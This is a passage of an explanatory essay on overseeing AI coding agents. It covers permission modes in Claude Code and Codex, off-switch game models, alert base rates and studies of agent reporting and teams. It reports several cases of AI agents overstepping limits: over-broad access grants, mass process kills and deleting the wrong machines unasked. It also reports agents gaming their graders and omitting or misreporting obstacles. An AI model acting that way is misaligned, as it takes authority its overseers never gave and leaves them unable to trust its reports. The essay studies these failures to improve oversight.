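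Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a regression for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and that it is not a drop-in replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. None of the studies measures how many dangerous commands a careful developer would catch on a project they know well, and the case for replacing attentive approvers depends on that number.

In the meantime, some users check the agent's work themselves on certain tasks. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the business software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand when a session touches production systems. Kai Zhou at Nuro similarly checks each review before it goes out when the agent reviews another team's code on his behalf.

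Both companies also studied their own products, and both gain from fewer interruptions. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, and Anthropic reports that adopters on its business plans ship about 25 percent more pull requests. These interests do not make the results wrong, and Anthropic published unfavorable figures such as the 17 percent, but the companies chose which tests to run.

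The day after the August announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that 11 percent of dangerous commands still got through and asked for more independent confirmation, especially on prompt injection. Independent work published since then has supported the companies' claims about people more than their claims about the AI reviewers. Two surveys found that approving actions without reading them closely is widespread, while tests by Wu, Chen and colleagues found that much of the harm still occurred under auto mode's design, at least with a substitute model.

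According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, all interactive terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode, whatever the customer's plan. Auto mode still does not approve some actions, such as deleting certain critical folders or using any tool that the user has written a rule to ask about first.

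## What the AI may decide and what is kept for the human

People at Anthropic decided in advance which actions auto mode should never approve, and every arrangement with an AI in the loop depends on many such decisions. They are easier to follow if we separate four kinds of authority that "permission" can mean. The table shows who holds each kind in Codex when Auto-review is on.

| Authority | What its holder may do | Who holds it in Codex |
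|---|---|---|
| To act | Do something without asking anyone | The acting agent, inside the sandbox |
| To permit | Allow or refuse an act that another proposes | The AI reviewer, for most requests to leave the sandbox |
| To overrule | Replace a decision that someone else has made | The user, within limits |
| To change the rules | Settle who may do what from then on | The user, and above the user the organisation |

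An AI system may need a person's permission before it acts, or it may run on its own while a person can overrule it. The European Union's AI Act requires that people have the authority to overrule high-risk systems.

People often change the rules when they mean to permit only one act. A developer who answers a prompt with "yes, and don't ask again" permits that command and every later command of that type. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets shell commands run without asking. Rules that allow any shell command accounted for 5 percent, and rules for an interpreter such as Python accounted for another 43 percent. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

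### Why an agent should not set its own limits

Suppose the rules *R* allow an agent a set of actions *A(R)*. If that set includes replacing *R* with any other rules *R′*, the agent can do anything in *A(R′)* by first changing the rules and then acting. It is therefore effectively permitted to do anything that at least one set of rules it could write would allow, and *R* limits it only until it replaces *R*.

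This argument holds even if the agent means no harm. An agent that runs into a limit while fixing a bug might loosen the limit as one more step of the repair and report the bug as fixed.

Changes to the rules can also look like ordinary work. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to create a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch between the request and the role. The shell handles creating a role like any other command, but the command grants authority, and whoever received this role could have granted more. A check on rule changes therefore has to cover grants of access as well as edits to the agent's own settings.

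An AI can still help people set rules. OpenAI suggests that users ask Codex to analyse the records of past reviews before they change its policy or permissions. The person still makes the change, which keeps the two roles separate, but the separation is weak if the person accepts the suggestions without reading them.

Letting an agent tighten its own limits is less dangerous than letting it loosen them, because it gains no new permitted actions. The exception is a limit that also restricts other people. For example, an agent that locked its settings file against all further edits would tighten its own rules but also prevent its overseer from revising them.

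### Whose rule prevails

Codex and Claude Code both give the organisation more authority than the user. In Codex, an organisation can replace part of the reviewer's policy with its own text, and a user can write a local policy, but the organisation's requirements take precedence. In Claude Code, administrators can set the default mode for everyone or turn auto mode off. The American company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees and no longer depends on manually maintained lists of allowed commands.

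The AI reviewer ranks below both, and its approvals don't change the rules. When Codex's reviewer approves a request, that one command runs, but the list of folders the agent may edit and the block on network access stay the same.

Some kinds of action stay blocked inside the mode even if the user approves them. In Claude Code, sending data out of the company is one, and organisations can add others. Anthropic calls these rules hard denies, but they are less final than the name suggests because they bind only the classifier. A user can still go around it, but has to do so deliberately rather than by clicking through a prompt. An organisation that wants to stop its own staff needs another barrier, such as a network block.

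Codex lets the user approve a single retry of a refused action, subject to review. The user selects one from a list of up to ten recent refusals, and Codex attaches a note of the user's approval to that exact action. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions, and the reviewer can refuse again if the policy doesn't let the user authorize that class of action.

A person who overrules Codex's reviewer has to name the action they are approving, and the approval expires once that action has run. These limits guard against the error Claude Code's classifier made when it treated one approval as a standing permission.

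The AI can refuse an action even when the user has explicitly approved it. In principle, the refusal comes from whoever wrote the policy, and the AI only applies it. In practice, the AI has to interpret the policy, so it may misread it and wrongly refuse the user, who has no further appeal inside the mode. This seems acceptable because the user can still act by other means and because the AI can refuse only a "go". An AI that could review and refuse a "stop" would be much more worrying.

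### Microsoft's draft code

The software around the model enforces most of this ranking in Codex and Claude Code. Microsoft proposes to train a ranking into the model itself. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds in-house. According to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, Microsoft's single overriding objective is that humans retain meaningful control over AI.

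Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) explains that Microsoft's code takes priority over the policies of the operator (the organisation that runs the model), which in turn take priority over the user's instructions. Operators and users can customise a great deal, but they cannot override the code's Absolute Constraints, which forbid things like help with biological weapons, or its Human Control Requirements, which oblige a model to respect any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut it down. The model may not set its own goals, raise its own level of access, get round the restrictions of its environment or hide traces of its actions from human auditors. It must also stop working when its authorisation expires, so that an agent does not keep its authority indefinitely if its overseer forgets about it.

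The draft ranks human control above finishing the task. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, a model should fail a job it can complete only by breaking a rule. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* adds that models must treat any violation as a failure. If a violation only lowered a model's score in training, a valuable enough task could make up for it, but treating every violation as a failure removes that incentive, provided someone detects the violation. Microsoft accepts that its models may be less general, less autonomous or less capable as a result of putting human control first.

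InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes one of the draft's test scenarios, in which a model stops a file transfer without reversing the steps already completed. The person said only "stop" and may want to keep the files that have arrived, so whether to undo those steps is a separate decision that stays with the person.

Another scenario tests whether a model refuses to make a high-stakes personal decision for a user. Most limits on an AI guard against its taking more authority than people gave it, but this one requires the model to decline authority the user offers. That is harder to justify, since adults often delegate important decisions to lawyers and doctors. The best argument for it is probably that a lawyer is accountable for bad advice and the model is not.

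Microsoft had not trained any model on the draft when it published it, so there is no evidence yet about how well such a model would behave. It planned to revise the draft after a six-week consultation and use it to guide development from 2027. The examples in the appendix are synthetic conversations generated by one of Microsoft's own models, and they are quite different from the work of an agent on a company's servers. Training makes a model tend to behave in a certain way, while a sandbox restricts what it can do, so the draft would protect people better if it were combined with a sandbox.

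### Which decisions to keep for a person

The usual criteria for keeping a decision for a human are reversibility, severity, speed and sensitivity. Anthropic combined reversibility and severity in a 0-to-10 scale for grading harm in Claude Code sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Anthropic used a separate scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

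In examples like these, actions that are hard to undo are usually also seriously harmful. But an email that gives the wrong room for a meeting cannot be unsent, and nobody needs to approve every email for that reason. Conversely, a hospital's booking system can be restored after an hour offline, but the outage may still do serious harm. The case for a human decision is strongest when an action is both harmful and hard to undo. For other actions, the estimated size of the harm is a better guide than whether the action can be undone.

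The need for speed is often a reason not to leave a decision to a human. In emergency braking, for example, people can decide only in advance, by setting the rules for when the brakes apply. When nothing is urgent, the same reasoning supports waiting for a person. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Waiting ten minutes for a person to review them would presumably have done little harm compared with losing those runs.

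Sensitivity covers harm that leaves no visible damage. A test based on reversibility would always allow reading a file, because reading changes nothing, but if the wrong person reads a medical record, the disclosure can't be undone. Destination also matters, and Anthropic's classifier has separate rules for where secrets and other confidential information may go.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, also lists behaviour that is unusual for the agent and boundaries that the user has set as triggers for human approval. Both depend on facts outside the action. For example, a command that one agent runs every day may warrant asking a human when another agent runs it for the first time.

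### Autonomy by track record

Under these criteria, a new agent would have the same authority as one that has worked without error for a year. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends that developers use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that the agent earns its autonomy instead of receiving it by default. Organisations treat new employees in much the same way. The approach is sensible for frequent, recoverable errors, because they soon show up in the data.

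Rare disasters are harder to rule out from a clean record. If an agent has taken *n* independent actions without causing harm, we can be 95 percent confident only that its rate of harmful actions is below about 3/*n* (from solving (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the rate *q*). A clean record of 1,000 actions is compatible with a rate of 0.3 percent, or about 30 harmful actions in the next 10,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes around 300,000 clean actions. A company can collect that many for file edits but is unlikely to for changes to a payroll system.

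The record also has to be about the same agent and the same work. A new version of the underlying model may behave differently, and a thousand successful tests are little evidence that an agent can be trusted with deletions. A record of human approvals may reflect the approvers' habits as much as the agent's reliability. If users approve nearly everything, an agent could look trustworthy by that measure even if its work gave little reason to trust it.

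An agent may also be able to influence its performance data. Digital Trends reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked, hacked into the system grading their performance. If good marks bring more autonomy, an agent could loosen its own limits by controlling its marks, so the rule against agents setting their own limits should extend to the records people use to set them.

One way to build an agent's track record on dangerous actions is to have it propose an action, have a person decide without seeing the proposal, and count how often they disagree. This is slow and requires a person who thinks about each decision, but collecting the evidence doesn't put the production database at risk.

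### Two hard cases

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work) in a shared code repository. Deleting a branch is sometimes trivial and sometimes a serious loss, depending on whether anyone has merged the work into the main code and whether a copy exists elsewhere. The task isn't urgent, and the data may not be sensitive. The criteria can't settle whether the agent may delete a branch on its own, because the answer depends on which branch it is, and the instruction doesn't define "old".

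Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete old branches. Forty have seen no activity for six months, and 4 of those contain work that exists nowhere else. If the agent asks about each deletion, the developer gets 40 prompts, 36 of them pointless, and will probably stop reading before the important ones appear. If the agent deletes all 40 without asking, it destroys the work in those 4. It is better for the agent to do everything that needs no decision, such as finding the branches and checking which ones contain unique work, and then show the developer one list with the 4 doubtful branches at the top. The developer decides what counts as old, and the agent carries out the decision.

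Developers engage with questions of this size, judging by how often Claude Code users reject its plans. The approval should cover that exact list, just as Codex's override covers one exact action. If the agent later finds another branch, it needs to ask again.

Steps that are harmless individually can be harmful together. For example, an agent might keep a storage system tidy by deleting one old backup each night. If there are ten backups, the first deletion is no great loss because nine remain. But later deletions remove those copies too, and after the tenth night nobody can restore anything. A reviewer that judges each command separately could approve all ten.

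The refusal limits in Codex and Claude Code would not catch this, because they count refusals and all ten requests were approved. This case needs a limit on the total effect, such as a minimum number of backups or a maximum amount of data deleted per month, beyond which the system escalates to a person. The storage system has to track the total, because an agent's own count would restart from zero if it began a new session each night or split the work among several subagents. The person who sets the limit may not foresee every total that matters, so the agent's own summary of what it has done over a month is still worth reading.

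### When the AI should ask

Asking about everything wears people out and asking about nothing leaves them with no say, so an agent needs some way to tell when a question is worth its cost. A simple model makes a good starting point. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot R considers an action that would be worth *U* to a human H. R does not know *U* exactly. It has three choices:

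- act at once and bypass H, which yields *U*;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, in which case H either lets it go ahead or switches R off.

If H is rational and knows *U*, H approves the action when *U* is positive and otherwise switches R off, so waiting yields the larger of *U* and 0. On average this is at least as good as always acting or never acting, and strictly better if R thinks *U* could be positive or negative. A robot that shares H's goals but is unsure of *U* therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. If R knew *U* exactly, it would gain nothing by waiting, but H would not need the switch either, because R would always do what H wanted.

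Suppose an action has probability *p* = 0.8 of being good, with a benefit *B* = 10 if it is good and a loss *L* = 30 if it is bad. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. Asking a perfect overseer first is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the overseer stops every bad action. The gain from asking is 6.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains how overseers' mistakes change a robot's incentives. A robot that is very sure of what the human wants, and knows that the human errs, has less reason to let the human switch it off. A robot that is too unsure will defer so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns the human's preferences from what the human communicates. The robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human's rationality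 is limited, the robot must be uncertain to keep deferring. The paper therefore warns against building AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

Both results can be put into a rule with three more quantities. Let *h* be the overseer's catch rate, the share of bad actions that the overseer refuses. Let *r* be the share of good actions that the overseer wrongly refuses, and *c* the cost of asking. Acting is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking is worth *p*(1 − *r*)*B* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*L* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other, asking beats acting when

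(1 − *p*)*hL* − *prB* > *c*.

The first term is the harm the overseer prevents, and the second is the good work the overseer blocks by mistake. When *p* = 1, the left side is −*rB*, so an agent that is certain it is right never gains by asking a fallible person.

The table applies the rule to the same action with different overseers. The second row uses the 13.6 percent catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers and the 3 percent of prompts that Claude Code users reject. The last two rows, where the overseer is auto mode's reviewer, use its results on plainly dangerous commands and ordinary traffic, then its much worse results on the ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues devised.

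| Who answers | *h* | *r* | Gain from asking, before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect overseer | 1 | 0 | 6.00 |
| A person clicking through prompts | 0.136 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| AI reviewer, clear cases | 0.89 | 0.004 | 5.31 |
| AI reviewer, ambiguous tasks | 0.297 | 0.319 | −0.77 |

The person clicking through prompts adds about a tenth of what a perfect overseer would, and an interruption is not worthwhile if its burden exceeds 0.58. In the last row, the reviewer blocks so much good work that acting without consulting it is better. This underestimates auto mode, because an agent that meets a refusal often finds another route and loses only part of the benefit. The 3 percent is also a rough value for *r*, because some of the rejected prompts deserved rejection.

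An agent can also do nothing, which is worth 0, and with a weak overseer that can be the best choice. If *p* is 0.7 in the example, acting now loses 2 on average. Asking the person who clicks through prompts is better than acting, but it is still worth only 0.7 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.864 × 30, or about −0.99, even before subtracting the burden of the question. The agent should drop the idea rather than ask, because this person may not be reading the prompts and will approve most bad actions along with the good ones.

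If a bad action can be undone, the loss *L* is replaced by the expected loss *du* + (1 − *d*)*L*, where *d* is the probability that someone notices in time and *u* is the loss from undoing it. With *d* = 0.9 and *u* = 2, the loss of 30 shrinks to 4.8, and the gain from asking a perfect overseer falls from 6 to 0.96. For the person clicking through prompts, the gain falls to −0.11, so the questions do more harm than good even if asking takes no time or effort. If nobody is likely to notice the mistake, *d* is close to zero and being able to undo the action makes almost no difference.

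The model treats *h* and *c* as fixed, but each question affects the next. If *h* falls from 17 to 5 percent, as it did for Anthropic's testers over a long session, the gain from asking in the example falls from 0.78 to 0.06. Because each question takes attention from later ones, an agent would do best to save its questions for the actions with the largest (1 − *p*)*L*. A repeated game could represent this, along with what the agent learns from each answer, but the signalling paper leaves this to future work.

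The model also leaves out everyone except R and H. The value *U* is what the action is worth to the overseer, and a developer may be content with a deletion that causes a colleague serious trouble. The model evaluates actions one at a time, so it would permit deleting each of the ten backups. It also assumes that a question has only two possible answers, though the most useful reply is often a qualified one, such as "yes, but leave the last four".

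The formula's most doubtful assumption is that the agent estimates *p* well and that its objective matches the overseer's. Suppose an agent estimates *p* at 0.99 when the true value is 0.8. It calculates that even a perfect overseer would add only 0.01 × 30 = 0.3. That is less than the 0.5 lost by asking, so the agent goes ahead and forgoes a real gain of 0.2 × 30 = 6. Overconfident agents ask too little in the cases where they are wrong, and training agents to finish tasks may encourage overconfidence. A fixed list of actions that always need a person's approval does not depend on the agent's estimate, which is a good reason to keep one even where the formula would let the agent proceed.

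## What the AI reports, when, and to whom

An agent can ask its overseer a question, raise an alarm, summarise its progress or leave a record for someone to read later. Each of these reports helps with a different decision and is of little use once that decision has been made.

### Four kinds of report

An *alert* is a warning that something may be going wrong, and it helps the overseer decide whether to step in now. A *request for a decision* describes one proposed action, and the agent waits for an answer. A *progress summary* condenses what the agent has done so the overseer can decide whether the work should continue in the same direction and, at the end, whether to accept it. A *log* is the full record of the agent's actions in order. People use it afterwards to find out what went wrong, repair it and change the rules.

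| Report | Decision it serves | When it is still useful |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Whether to intervene | Until the intervention window closes |
| Request for a decision | Whether one action goes ahead | While the action waits |
| Progress summary | Whether to continue, redirect or accept the work | Until other people build on the work |
| Log | What to repair and which rules to change | As long as someone keeps it |

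Mixing these up causes trouble. If an agent writes "next I'll remove the old branches" in the middle of a progress summary and then removes them, the overseer had no reason to think that the message was their chance to object. Similarly, a warning doesn't work as an alert if it sits in a log that nobody opens until Friday.

On the ten-level scale of automation, levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in whether the computer informs the person always, on request or at its own discretion. The scale therefore treats control over what the person is told as part of the machine's authority. If an overseer reads only an agent's summaries, the agent is at level 9 for anything it leaves out. A complete log moves it to level 8, because the overseer can look up what the summaries omit.

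### How many alerts are real

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful, and a check sends the overseer an alert for every action it finds suspicious. The 10 is an assumption. The table compares two settings of the check, using the error rates of Anthropic's classifier with and without its second stage. (In Claude Code itself, most blocked actions go back to the agent, and no person sees them.)

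| | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 17% | 6.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.4% | 8.5% |
| Real alerts | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| False alerts | 40 | 849 |
| All alerts | about 48 | about 860 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 17% | 1.1% |

The strict check catches one more harmful action than the lenient check but also raises about 800 more false alerts. There is a 58 percent chance that its first fifty alerts are all false, and after fifty false alerts in a row it is reasonable to expect another. The overseer will therefore probably soon stop believing them. With the lenient check, there is only a 15 percent chance that the first ten alerts are all false, so the overseer will usually see a real alert early enough to learn that they are worth reading.

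The stricter check can even cause the overseer to catch less harm. An overseer who can examine 100 alerts properly can cover everything the lenient check sends, including all 8 real alerts. Under the strict check, the same overseer would examine 100 of 860 alerts and find about 1 real one. The strict check does better only if the overseer examines more than about 760 of its alerts with equal care.

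These results depend heavily on how common harmful actions are. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, 68 percent of the lenient check's alerts would be real, compared with 10 percent of the strict check's. As an agent becomes safer, a smaller share of the alerts about it will be real, unless the check's false-alarm rate also falls.

A company could apply the strict check only to the few actions that could do severe and permanent damage. If 200 of the 10,000 actions are in this group, an 8.5 percent false-alarm rate produces about 17 false alerts, few enough for a person to read.

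Harm can also occur without an alert. On average, 1.7 harmful actions get past the lenient check, and the overseer can learn about them only from a summary or a log.

### When the agent writes its own report

The acting agent usually writes the progress summary, so the overseer judges the agent's work by the agent's account of it. That account can be wrong because the agent is mistaken, states something false, or leaves something out.

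In November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, that did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests but worse on reporting. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), which describes them as "more likely to omit known obstacles", such as a missing file, "when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

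The word "known" means the model had noticed the problem, but not that it meant to mislead anyone. The omissions may come from keeping reports short. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises that both models produce better results with less output, and a shorter account has to leave something out. OpenAI also found that instructions it added to Codex substantially reduce the omissions, which would fit that explanation. Either way, an overseer who needed to know about the missing file isn't told.

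OpenAI had reportedly already cancelled another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, one reason was that the model was not honest with testers about which actions it had taken. It also used outside tools without permission. An agent with both faults is especially hard to oversee, because the overseer neither approves its actions beforehand nor hears about them afterwards.

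Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. If an agent writes that all the tests passed, the overseer can run the tests. If it guessed the contents of a missing file and doesn't mention it, the overseer has no reason to ask. As an invented example, suppose an agent meets a serious obstacle in 20 percent of its tasks. If it fails to report 30 percent of those obstacles, about 7 percent of the summaries that mention no obstacle come from tasks that had one. If it fails to report 60 percent, the figure is about 13 percent. The overseer can't tell from the summary how often the agent omits obstacles.

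An honest report can also come too late. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal work, a user authorised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to delete three virtual machines (computers that exist only as software). It couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, killed their running processes and removed working copies of code. Later it acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be gone. It should have reported the problem when the names didn't match and asked the overseer to decide what to do.

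An agent told to be more forthcoming, as OpenAI does in Codex, still writes the account of its own work. An overseer who wants more protection can read the raw records alongside the summary, have a separate system write the summary, or set up a reporting line that bypasses the agents doing the work.

### Raw records beside the summary

Raw records should be the hardest to distort, but people have to find the problem in them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm, who used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that works in a web browser. The interface displays a *trace* of the agent's work, with its plan, a description of each action, screenshots and summaries.

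In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: putting a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, collecting tuna recipes from a website, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among the completed attempts, the person and agent together got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9, the recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium in 10 of 12. The most common aquarium error, which happened six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

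The one failed pizza order shows a limit of traces. One participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the browser had added only two. The log was the agent's description of its actions, so reading it was no more of a check than reading a summary. A raw record is independent only if something other than the agent produces it. Examples are the contents of the cart and the list of files a command changed.

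In the second study, the researchers kept the full trace available but added three shorter displays to use in its place. The flowchart display showed the agent's steps in order. The citation display was a written answer with links to the screenshots that supported it. The specification display was a checklist of what a correct answer required, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether the answers from finished tasks were correct.

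| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. That helps explain why the flowchart did worst, since it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent carried out each one. However, each display had its own tasks, which may account for some of the difference. The researchers call the study exploratory.

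In the third, more controlled study, twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with a new interface. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The new interface added the checklist and assumptions to the full trace and linked each item to its evidence. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy was 77 percent with the new interface and 73 percent with the ordinary trace, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

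The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so even this small gain did not come from catching more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old one. With twelve people the estimates are very uncertain, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rightly find the rise in confidence worrying.

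Part of the cause may be that the ticks in the checklist came from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green check mark. The interface made the agent's self-report easier to read but didn't check it independently. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden some differences between the interfaces, and few people would do it every day.

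The list of assumptions was probably the most useful part of the new display, and participants praised it in both later studies. For example, the agent assumed that the family visiting the aquarium did not live in Washington State, where residents can get a different price. Only two of the twelve people in the first study noticed this assumption. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found, and whether a requirement had failed or the agent had found no evidence either way. An agent's summary is likely to omit this information, and a list of completed actions will not reveal it.

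### A separate reporter

Few overseers will read thousands of raw records, so another AI could read and summarize them. Because that AI has no part in the work, it has nothing to gain from making the work look good. OpenAI's security team already uses an AI this way to read Codex logs.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, used a model in this role for research. To find out what the agents in a team had noticed and how they had reacted, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and answer five yes-or-no questions about each agent, such as whether it had discovered a harmful outcome and whether it had tried to fix it. The model had to answer "no" unless it could quote the transcript word for word as evidence. A reporter for an overseer could work under the same rule, so that the overseer could check a claim by reading one quotation instead of a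 whole log.

The rule protects against invented findings but not against missed ones. A separate reporter will miss some things, as any check does, and if it is the same model as the acting agent, it may miss the same things. Its reports also depend on the material it receives. Given the pizza log, it would have reported three added items. Anthropic hides the agent's own prose from its classifier, and the same precaution makes sense for a reporter, which should work from commands and their results where it can.

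A separate reporter takes less of the overseer's time than raw records do, but it is a second AI that the overseer has to trust. Using both works well, with the reporter pointing to the few records that a person ought to open.

### Reports that pass through tiers

In larger systems, a report may go first to another AI, which decides whether anyone higher up should see it. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2025) describes such a system for medical questions, modelled on how a nurse passes a difficult case to a physician and then to a specialist. One agent chooses the expertise a case needs, and another assigns the chosen experts to three tiers. Each expert is an AI agent that reports a risk level, its confidence in that level, its reasoning and whether it recommends escalating the case. A single recommendation to escalate is enough for a case to go up, but the next tier may refuse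 it and send it back with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides.

The system beat the alternatives on four of five medical safety benchmarks, by up to 8.2 percentage points. Removing agents from any tier made it less safe. Removing all three agents in the lowest tier reduced safety the most, and removing the single agent at the top reduced it the least. Using the strongest models only in the lowest tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere. Companies usually allocate expertise the other way, but this arrangement makes sense for reporting, since the higher tiers can only deal with what the lowest tier detects.

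Higher tiers accepted 85.0 percent of escalations from tier 1 to tier 2 and 70.1 percent from tier 2 to tier 3. If the two decisions were independent, a case that both lower tiers wanted to escalate would reach the top tier about 60 percent of the time. Many of the refusals may have been right, and a tier that refused nothing would pass on every false alarm. But an agent that raises a concern cannot bypass a tier that wrongly refuses it. The researchers also added agents instructed to play down risks and resist escalating. Safety fell as more of these agents were added, though less than in two rival systems.

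Requests for a human came more often from agents with high confidence, which Kim and colleagues call counterintuitive. This is less surprising because each agent reports confidence in its assessment of the risk, and an agent that is 95 percent sure a case is critical has good reason to ask for a doctor. A rule that escalated only uncertain cases would miss that one.

Six doctors then reviewed 20 triage cases, in which the task is to decide who gets treatment first. The system alone got 8 right (40 percent). With the doctors' feedback it got 12 right (60 percent), because the feedback corrected four answers and made none wrong. The doctors averaged 51.8 percent without the system's help, so the combination did better than either did alone. But the sample is small. If feedback were equally likely to correct an answer or make one wrong, all four changes would still be corrections one time in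 sixteen. The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case had needed a human (a reliability of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on whether the final recommendations were appropriate (0.26).

### Teams in which nobody raises the alarm

Tiers help only if someone notices the problem and thinks it is their job to pass it on. Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether agents do this as reliably in a team as they do alone. In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 percent of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No agent could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the safety goal, at $4,000 each and discharging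 the other 73 patients at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it into eight modules and gave each to a different coder agent. All the agents in a run used the same Claude model. Teams caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points with two less capable models. On another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a different setup.

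The transcripts suggest why. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to discover the harm, and to try to fix it once they had found it. Agents in teams kept to their own modules and ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as another agent's responsibility. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility* and have studied it in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Across all five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. That gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it. The evidence was weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

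The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table gives the average gain on the sepsis task over the unchanged team.

| Change | Gain in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| A safety specification that the manager writes for everyone | 15.2 points |
| A named safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Specification and safety lead together | 31.8 points |

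The named safety lead was one of the coders, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. The lead helped a lot on average but unevenly across models, and only the combination was reliable. The specification did not lead to more testing or more discoveries, so it seems to have worked differently, by making each coder more cautious. The group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models but did not reliably close the gap. A channel open to everyone gives agents a place to report a problem but does not make any of them responsible for reporting it.

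Having agents review each other's modules did not close the gap on the sepsis task either, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Requiring coders to escalate any safety concern they saw to the manager also failed to close it. The rule made the manager responsible for dealing with concerns, but coders who never ran the finished software had no concerns to escalate.

A third set of tests put the safety role outside the chain of command. Teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with dubious aims such as getting round sanctions. An ethics lead with authority over the team raised the ethics scores that an AI judge gave Opus 4.1 teams' proposals above the single agent's. Adding a safety specification worked best. The ethics lead is the closest the experiments come to a reporting line that bypasses the team, but they do not show what such a line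 would achieve alone, because the lead could also give orders.

The experiments also leave out the overseer. The two goals in the sepsis task conflicted, so the agents had to decide for themselves how many patients to miss in order to save money. In a hospital, an agent should refer that decision to a person. The results suggest that the overseer should assign one agent to test the whole system and report such conflicts directly to a named person. The experiments used only Claude models, so the same changes may not work for teams of other models.

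### Telling people outside the organisation

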